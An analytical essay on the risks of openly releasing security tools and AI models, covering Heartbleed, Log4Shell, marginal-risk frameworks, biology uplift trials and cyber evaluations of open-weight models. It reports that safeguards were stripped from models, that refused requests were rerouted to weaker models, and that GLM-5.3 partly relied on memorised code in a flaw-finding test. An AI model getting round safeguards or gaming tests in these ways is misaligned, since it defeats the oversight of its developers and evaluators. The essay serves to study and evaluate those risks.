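*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared software flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws disclosed more narrowly. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. Telling the software maker first and the public later therefore seems to help, and most security researchers now do this.

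Open source software might be easier to attack because anyone can study the code. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College tested this by matching 400 million alerts, collected over two years from systems that watch networks for intruders, with the software flaws involved, according to HITB's *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (2010). In a passage quoted by LinuxInsider, he wrote that attackers exploited flaws in open source software sooner, more often and across more targets than flaws in closed software.

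This is fairly good evidence that readable code helps attackers once somebody finds a flaw, but it doesn't show that open source software is less safe overall. Ransbotham, in *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, points out that readers may also find flaws before release, which never appear in the data. An open program with half as many flaws, each attacked a little more, could still be safer. The alerts also cover only attacks that the monitoring systems recognise, and open code may make it easier to write the detection rules. In the honeypot study, attackers went after 13 percent of the flaws in open source products and 13 percent of those in products from publicly traded companies, although that is a simple count from a small sample.

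Attackers never exploit most software flaws. The security firm RiskSense found published attack code for 89 of 2,694 flaws in 54 large open source projects, or 3.3 percent, according to Dark Reading's *Flaws Found in Some Open Source Projects Exploited More Often*. In the most targeted projects, the share was at least 10 percent.

### Heartbleed and Log4Shell

Supporters of open source often say that if enough people read the code, someone will spot any mistake. The R Street Institute says this scrutiny "reliably produces more resilient, more trusted" software than any one institution can build in private. Two famous flaws are a good test of this claim because both were in code that much of the internet used.

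Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, the open source library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A browser could send a short message and ask the server to repeat it, to check that the connection was still alive. The browser also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and get back the character followed by whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret encryption key.

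A German doctoral student contributed the code, and an OpenSSL developer reviewed it but missed the mistake. OpenSSL released the flawed code in March 2012, and the flaw remained for two years until Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it independently. Mehta was reading the code line by line. The Codenomicon engineers were working on a tool that tests programs by sending them odd messages, a method that also works on closed software.

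OpenSSL announced the Heartbleed flaw and released a fix on 7 April 2014. Two days later, about 11 percent of popular encrypted websites were still vulnerable, and two months later about 3 percent were. Attackers still took the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency, and a breach of 4.5 million patients' records at an American hospital chain reportedly began with Heartbleed. Fixing the software didn't replace keys that attackers had already copied, and many sites never replaced theirs.

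Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, an open source library that Java programs use to log events. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a contributed feature that let Log4j look up information at an address included in a log message. If the address belonged to an attacker, Log4j could download and run a program from it. Because programs often log what users type, an attacker could take over a server by typing one line into a login form or, in the game Minecraft, into the chat.

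The Log4j flaw went unreported for eight years. Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported it privately to the maintainers on 24 November 2021. Attackers were using it by about 1 December, and it became public on the 9th. A fix came out within a day, but it was incomplete, and the maintainers needed three more versions before the end of the month. Installing them took much longer because Log4j was built into thousands of other products, whose users often didn't know they had it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, about 16 years of one person's work. A federal review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. It also found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, and no significant ones on critical infrastructure.

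Both flaws count against the claim about many readers, since they passed a maintainer's review and then stayed in public view for years. This was probably mainly because few people were reading the code. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Even careful readers miss a lot. The R Street Institute itself reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security audits, and in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool.

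Closed software doesn't clearly do better. In 2020 researchers found a serious flaw that had been in Microsoft's Windows server software for 17 years. Openness helped most once somebody did look. Mehta needed nobody's permission to read OpenSSL, and anyone could check the first Log4j fix and find it incomplete. (The XZ Utils backdoor, which came to light within weeks, is a better advertisement for public code, but it also took some luck.)

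### What kept the losses down

Patches were the most important protection against software flaws. One group can write a patch, often in days, and send it to millions of computers almost for free. The patch removes the flaw completely, however many people know how to exploit it, so publishing an exploit helps attackers only for a while. How long depends mostly on how quickly people install the patch.

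Attackers also needed skill and patience, and publishing a tool for one step of a crime does less harm when the other steps are hard. Metasploit makes it easy to exploit a known flaw on a known computer, but the gang in the Russian banks still had to find a way in, learn how each bank moved money, avoid notice and collect the proceeds.

Finally, most losses were limited and recoverable. A bank can refund a customer, and a company can restore its files from backups. This matters a great deal for a policy of allowing things first and fixing problems later, because society can learn from a mistake and adjust when the harm is limited and temporary.

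Encryption was different because no patch could stop criminals from using PGP. The harm stayed small because few criminals used it and the police had other ways to investigate. Encryption is also mainly defensive. It protects a great many people from thieves, and it helps criminals mostly by hiding crimes they commit with other tools.

Some cases fit these explanations badly.

The worst case is NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record. The Russian military launched it against Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread around the world, wiping computers at companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue, attack code that the US National Security Agency had kept secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it online that April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many victims hadn't installed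 it. NotPetya also stole passwords with a version of Mimikatz, an openly available tool, which let it into computers that did have the patch. This is awkward for supporters of open release, because a public tool contributed to the damage even though the main flaw could be fixed. The case is also awkward for their critics, because EternalBlue came from a secret government store and not from an open source project.

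A month before NotPetya, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. Some harms from cyberattacks, such as delayed operations and leaked medical records, can't be undone.

Mirai is evidence against the idea that attackers still need skill. The program took over cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the source code in September 2016. Three weeks later, attackers used Mirai to knock out a company that directs internet traffic, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. Others have built new versions ever since. Many of the devices had no practical way to receive an update, so the usual fix didn't work, but the harm was still temporary.

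These exceptions are serious, but they don't change the overall pattern. For 30 years, people could download powerful attack tools, and the damage stayed small enough for the software economy to keep growing. This doesn't show that publishing every tool was wise, and it is only weak evidence about technologies whose victims can't fix the weakness being exploited, as software users can by installing a patch.

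### Why AI research may be different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers borrowed their views on publication from computer security without checking that they fit AI. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI developed in 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare, which security researchers had argued about software for years.

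Shevlane and Dafoe set out when such arguments hold. Publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It therefore gives the most help to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Different parts of a release help different people, and weights are especially useful to those who can't afford to train a model.

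Publishing dangerous information helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if a good solution exists and if they can spread it easily. Software flaws fit all three conditions well, but flaws in physical locks fit them less well. In 2003 a researcher showed how to make a building's master key from the key to a single room. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand. A design for a uranium centrifuge fits the conditions even less well, because it helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

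Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI is closer to locks than to software, because the weaknesses it exploits are hard to patch. AI systems can imitate people, so those weaknesses are often ordinary social habits. In one early case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone to get a company to send them money. Employees recognise their boss by voice, which is normally useful, and no patch can change that. Software might detect fake voices, but the company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They don't consider the other benefits of openness, which they accept might still outweigh the harm.

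The paper is right that whether publication helps defenders depends on whether they can act on what is published, and that the experience of software can't answer that for other kinds of harm. But its own examples leave room for doubt. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and found that the best detector of its articles was Grover itself. Social habits can change too. A company that has heard of voice cloning can require employees to call back on a known number before they send money. This is slower than a software update and some people will forget, but it costs very little.

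The best answer to Shevlane and Dafoe is the use of AI to find flaws in software, which they barely discuss. People can patch software, so by their own reasoning, publishing a model should look better here than for voice cloning, and far better than for biology. Defenders can run the same model on their own code, find the same flaws and repair them, as they did with SATAN and Metasploit.

Giving defenders a head start works better for a single flaw than for a model that can find many. Someone who finds a flaw like Log4Shell can tell the maintainers privately and give them time to write a patch. A developer that releases a model's weights can't do this for every flaw the model might find, because nobody has a list of them. The developer can give defenders the model a few weeks before everyone else, but after that attackers can use it to search any program they like, including programs that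 no longer have a maintainer. Metasploit mostly contained attacks on already published flaws, whereas a capable model can find new ones and do some of the skilled work that used to slow attackers down.

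## Measuring the misuse that an open release adds

Some attackers who use a newly released model would have succeeded without it, so a fair judgement of the release counts only the risk it adds, known as its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out the best-known method for estimating marginal risk. Some of its 25 authors work for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

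### The six steps

The method comes from computer security and has six steps. One of the paper's worked examples is the making of fake sexual images of people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of celebrities or of people they know.

2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram produced more than 100,000 of them with older technology.

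3. Describe the existing defences. Social networks can take the images down, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several sites.

4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the result, others need little skill to use it. A closed developer can block such requests. By 2024 open models had already harmed real victims.

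5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. These models run on a phone, so nobody can recall them, but websites can refuse to distribute versions tailored to this purpose.

6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. In this case, people will go on misusing the models that are already out, even if future ones have better safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of people making sexual images of others without their consent. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws, as of early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. Developers can't recall either kind of model once it is released, yet the added risks differed, so the inability to recall a model doesn't by itself determine how dangerous its release is.

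They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Some warnings about biology, for instance, were based on models' ability to give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but the same information was on the internet. An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but it doesn't show that open models increase it.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has limits. It isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the added benefit. It also covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

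### How the US government used it

The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, built its July 2024 report on open-weight models around marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from similar models with closed weights, greater than that from other technologies such as search engines, and greater than that from open models already in circulation.

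NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring them, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. But the test is hard to meet, because it excludes any risk that fails even one of the three conditions. NTIA also admitted that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive too late. It added that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

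### One release against three baselines

NTIA's conditions correspond roughly to three baselines: a world without AI, a world with only closed models, and a world that already has open models. The same release can look dangerous compared with one baseline and harmless compared with another. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from August 2025, is a good example because OpenAI published unusually detailed tests of it.

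*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers assumed the attacker was a skilled group that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss until it almost never refused a request, then trained it further on biology with access to a web browser.

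The altered model offered a lot compared with having no AI. It beat OpenAI's human expert baseline on written questions about the stages of a biological attack, though experts were better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Judged by test scores, gpt-oss offered an attacker little beyond what closed models could. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and about as well on tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. But OpenAI used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by tricking the real one. An ordinary user of o3 would meet refusals and might lose their account. If those safeguards worked perfectly, nearly everything gpt-oss could do for an attacker would count as added risk.

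Safeguards on closed models don't work perfectly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons, though it could not say that they meant harm. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one case in which an intermediary service passed the requests that Claude rejected to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the operator came back under new identities. In another case, the safeguards kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used a weaker one. Safeguards on a closed model therefore slow people down and give the developer a chance to notice them, but they protect less when a comparable model without safeguards is easy to get.

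gpt-oss added the least when compared with other open models of the time. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 already scored at or near its level. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by about three to five points. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates this lead.

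The right baseline depends on what the decision-maker can change. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't recall anyone else's, so the fair comparison is with the open models already available. A government that could restrict every future release should also ask what attackers would be left with if open models stopped improving. Comparing against a world without AI helps measure the total danger AI has added, but nobody can now choose that world.

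### Many small steps

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company concluded before the release that attackers could not fine-tune gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls High, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

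A developer can keep concluding that its releases don't significantly advance open models while the danger grows. Suppose each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percent over the best open model before it. That increase would seem insignificant, and tests with margins of error of several points couldn't detect it. But after 18 such releases, the chance would be 43 percent higher. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute risk too, because a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any one clear jump.

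Something like this may be happening. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models, including gpt-oss, on a SecureBio test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 percent, and a score of 31 percent is enough to beat the median expert. Beam came first, but four others were within a point of it.

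Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack and defence or expand the threat relative to comparable open models. The rating may well be correct, but the comparison with other open models would give the same result if all 13 were dangerous.

The reply to this objection is that blocking the latest model leaves the earlier ones available. If 13 models can already give the same advice, refusing to release a fourteenth prevents very little harm and deprives its users of its benefits. Those benefits also add up over many releases, just as small harms do. If every release brings more benefit than harm, so does the whole series. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject a rule that ignores small harms, but not one that weighs each harm against the benefit.

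This is a good reply for a developer acting alone, provided the developer can measure the small harms. It works less well when there are several developers. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and each expects the other to release. Each can truthfully say that its own release would add almost no misuse, so both release. The dangerous capability would have stayed unavailable if both had held back, but only an agreement or a law can ensure that they do.

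OpenAI's question about the High level used a fixed ceiling, which avoids the moving baseline. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still call OpenAI's approach "a moving target" in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, because the company applied its own internal framework without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Releasing models without presenting such tests seems to be normal. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards they propose, and most met none.

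### A formula for the added harm

The harm that a release adds can be broken into four parts:

added harm = *N* × Δ*p* × *L* × *f*

*N* is the number of people willing to attempt an attack. Δ*p* is the amount by which the release raises each person's chance of success. *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *f* is the share of that loss that defence fails to prevent. If 20 people are willing, the release raises each person's chance by 1 in 10,000, a successful attack costs $10 trillion and defence prevents half of the loss, the added harm is $10 billion. The $10 billion is an average over possible outcomes. Most likely there is no attack and no loss, but there is a small chance of a catastrophe.

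The misuse that an open release adds has to be calculated separately for each type of attacker. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that lone attackers gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can pool its skills and equipment to put that information and help to use. States gain proportionally less because they start with more. Insiders at a laboratory can get past checks that would stop an outsider.

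The misuse that a release adds also depends on how soon an equally capable model would be open anyway. If that would happen within six months, the release adds only the attacks that people could carry out sooner because of it, and *N* should count only the people who would try in those six months. NTIA recommended that the government track how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A short lag makes any single release matter less. But a developer who expects an equally capable model to be open anyway is predicting what other developers will do, and they may be predicting the same about that developer.

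Very little is known about *N*. Biological attacks are rare, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the usual explanation that few people want to commit one and those people rarely have the skill. Amodei worries that AI will supply the skill. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity on its own service and found about 35 research efforts that might be a cause for concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Those were scientific projects of uncertain purpose, so 35 isn't a count of would-be attackers. Monitoring can at least reveal such projects, but nobody can collect even this much information about a model that people run on their own machines.

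### How much models help novices

Studies of people using AI give a better idea of Δ*p* than written tests do. Models were beating experts on written tests by early 2025, when o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). But an attacker would have to act on the model's answers, and written tests don't measure whether they could.

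Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments biology problems to work on entirely at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between access to AI models and access to only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long task, either with models or without.

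Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but not AI took four of the tests, and novices with models outscored them on three. The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

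The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On SecureBio's virology test, experts scored 22 percent, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices evidently didn't know when to trust the model or what to ask it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative study, which took place in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had the internet with AI blocked. The other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests)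 switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks or told them which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without.

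AI may still have made a difference. With nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect, and its confidence interval for the core tasks runs from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with AI also got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

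The two studies are consistent if novices mostly lack practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily give them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But SecureBio and the think tank RAND analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, so the estimate of 1.4 may be too low for the models of late 2026.

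Other trials have been small, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier ones had as few as eight to ten participants. In Anthropic's test of its closed model Claude Opus 4, people using the model did 2.53 times as well as a control group, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

### Experts and open models

The evidence on experts is much thinner. The same comparison of trials lists one from 2024 in which 30 experts got no significant benefit from Claude 3, which is now far out of date. Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI. But experts could matter more than novices. If a model raises an expert's chance of success by a tenth, from 5 to 5.5 percent, it adds half a percentage point. If it raises a novice's chance of 0.01 percent by 42 percent, it adds only about 0.004 points. Helping one expert attacker would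 then add as much risk as helping 119 novices. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases were experts, which is one reason to take those cases seriously even without proof of bad intent.

All the trials above used closed models or mostly closed ones. Their results should still apply to open models fairly well. The laboratory trial removed the safety classifiers, as anyone can do with a downloaded model, and gpt-oss had roughly caught up with o3 on SecureBio's tests by the time the trial ended. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that her team tested several open-weight models and found them quite comparable to frontier models in capability. Removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". (Some developers try to leave dangerous material out of the training data instead.)

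Guerra adds that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attack with seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance of working, would succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

Olvera rightly concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low, but the relative increase can be large. Raising all seven steps from 50 to 60 percent takes the chance of success from 0.8 to 2.8 percent, more than three times as high. Even a small absolute increase can matter a great deal when a single success could kill millions of people. The laboratory trial offers some reassurance. Its pooled estimate was no higher for the three core tasks together than for a typical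 single task, so the gains didn't seem to multiply, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule that out.

### Why a vaccine is not a patch

Biological defence lacks the advantages of a software patch, which is quick to write, almost free to copy and completely effective once installed. Scientists may design a vaccine within days of reading a virus's genetic sequence, and AI may make them faster. But they must then test it on people and wait to see whether it works and is safe. Factories have to make billions of doses, health workers have to give them to one person at a time, and some people will refuse. The virus keeps spreading and changing, so the first vaccine may protect less well by the time it arrives.

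Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in under a year, which was a record, and most of the world then waited much longer. A head start of a few weeks, which is useful to security teams, therefore does little for vaccine makers. Drugs also need trials and factories, often work only if patients take them early, and can't undo infections the patient has already passed on.

Some defences can be in place before an attack. RAND's plan has four layers: limiting access to dangerous information, stopping attackers from buying the DNA they would need, detecting misuse early, and responding quickly enough to trace and deter attackers. The United States recently imposed new rules on orders for synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them measured praise, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Screening DNA orders is probably biology's closest equivalent to a software patch, because a few suppliers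 can protect everyone. But it has to work before the outbreak and cover nearly all the suppliers.

### A break-even case

The following case is illustrative. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to show how the calculation works, and only the benefit comes from a published estimate. Suppose that a release brings $12.4 billion of benefit over six months, after which an equal model would be open anyway. That is half of Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion a year in possible savings. Suppose also that a successful attack would start a pandemic costing $10 trillion, roughly the scale of the output lost to Covid-19. Then the benefit and the harm are equal when:

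added probability = $12.4 billion ÷ $10 trillion ≈ 0.12%

So if the release raises the probability of such a pandemic over those six months by more than about 1 in 800, it does more harm than good. In the formula, suppose 20 people are willing to try in that time and defence stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The release's harm then equals its benefit if it raises each person's chance of success, before defence is counted, by about 1 in 8,000.

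| Change to the case | Added probability of a pandemic at break-even | Rise in each attacker's chance at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Benefit of $0.5 billion | 0.005% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Pandemic costs $1 trillion | 1.2% | 1 in 800 |
| Pandemic costs $100 trillion | 0.012% | 1 in 80,000 |
| 2 willing attackers | 0.12% | 1 in 800 |
| 200 willing attackers | 0.12% | 1 in 80,000 |
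| Defence stops nine attacks in ten | 0.12% | 1 in 1,600 |
| Equal model arrives after 12 months | 0.25% | 1 in 8,000 |

If benefits and attacks both arrive at a steady rate, the length of the interval doesn't change the verdict, because doubling it doubles both the savings and the number of attempted attacks. A short interval does make both the benefit and the harm of one release small, which is a reason to worry less about either.

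The size of the benefit matters a good deal, and $12.4 billion is a generous estimate, because much of it is a transfer from closed developers and most customers could get it by switching to models already available. The row with $0.5 billion is closer to the direct evidence, which suggests that open models now save their users roughly $1 billion a year. That saving comes from all open models together. It would be inconsistent to credit one release with the benefits of every open model but count only the harm it adds to that of the others. A consistent comparison is either between all open models and none, or between one more release and those that already exist.

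The rise in each attacker's chance of success is the most uncertain input, and whether the expected harm exceeds the benefit depends on it. In the laboratory trial, 6.6 percent of people without AI finished the core tasks. If a real attack requires six further steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, a novice without AI has about a 0.1 percent chance overall. If AI multiplies that chance by 1.42, the trial's pooled estimate, it rises by about 1 in 2,300. With the other inputs unchanged, the expected harm is then $43 billion, over three times the benefit.

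If each of the six further steps instead has a 20 percent chance of success, the rise falls to about 1 in 560,000 and the expected harm to less than $0.2 billion. The benefit is then about 70 times the expected harm. The trial, the number of attackers and the pandemic are the same in both versions, so the assumed difficulty of the untested steps alone changes the expected harm by a factor of more than 200.

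Even the initial 6.6 percent is unreliable, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and weren't working with a dangerous virus. These calculations also compare having AI with having none. If existing open models already multiply an attacker's chance by 1.42, a new one that raises it by another 2 percent would add about $3 billion of harm in the first version and about $12 million in the second.

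More trials like Active Site's could narrow the estimate of how much a model helps with each task, but they can't measure an attacker's chance of completing the whole sequence, because a realistic test would involve making and releasing a biological weapon.

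## Weighing attackers' and defenders' gains from GLM-5.3

Researchers can test cyberattacks much more fully than biological ones. Without hurting anyone, they can build a copy of a company's network, let an AI model attack it and count how many steps of the break-in it completes. Governments and security companies already had many such tests when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Z.ai published the model's weights about two weeks later.

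GLM-5.3 is mainly a model for writing software, but it is also unusually good at attacking software, so its release is a good case for judging whether attackers or defenders gain more.

### How far behind open models were

The best baseline is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. Someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security could do 18 of the tasks, and eight required at least ten years' experience.

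To measure the lag, AISI looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind.

AISI also let the models attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. Across all the tests, the lag was about four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

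Open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A bank or a professional ransomware gang can easily afford $15, so the savings matter most to people with little money, including volunteer programmers and amateur criminals.

AISI warned that the lag might not stay this short, because closed models had suddenly improved a great deal in April. They improved most at building exploits, programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something its owner never allowed. Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but almost never exploited them successfully. Anthropic reported that it turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was far better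 at this. The research institute Epoch AI also concluded that it was a big jump.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. This was one of the main reasons the company didn't release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

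In July, open models still looked as if they might take a long time to catch up. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete the attack on The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, but that network has no defenders and doesn't penalise an attacker for setting off alarms.

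### What GLM-5.3 added

A month later, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic tested both on the same V8 flaws, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference that small could be due to chance.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but CAISI, which has no such interest, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Anthropic's result implies almost the same lag, since GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview. So open models' ability to write exploits had jumped too, after about the usual lag.

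Other tests compare GLM-5.3 with its predecessor. The first three rows of the table come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. The fourth comes from an internal Anthropic test, and the last from the security company Irregular, which ran similar but not identical tests on the closed model.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
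| Progress towards exploiting V8 (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Exploits built in two hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Taking full control of a program, out of 100 | 0 | 4 | 6 (Mythos Preview) |
| Attacks with several stages | None | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Z.ai drew attention to CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 came first. The IT company noze's analysis, *GLM-5.3* (2026), points out that the model only has to produce an input that triggers a flaw somebody has already found, although news reports described CyberGym as a test of finding flaws. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4 percent doesn't mean that it can break into Chrome half the time.

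GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws may be weaker than it looks. Irregular hid flaws in open source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts that the company reviewed, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Such memory helps much less with a real flaw that has been there from the start, because there is no clean version to compare it with.

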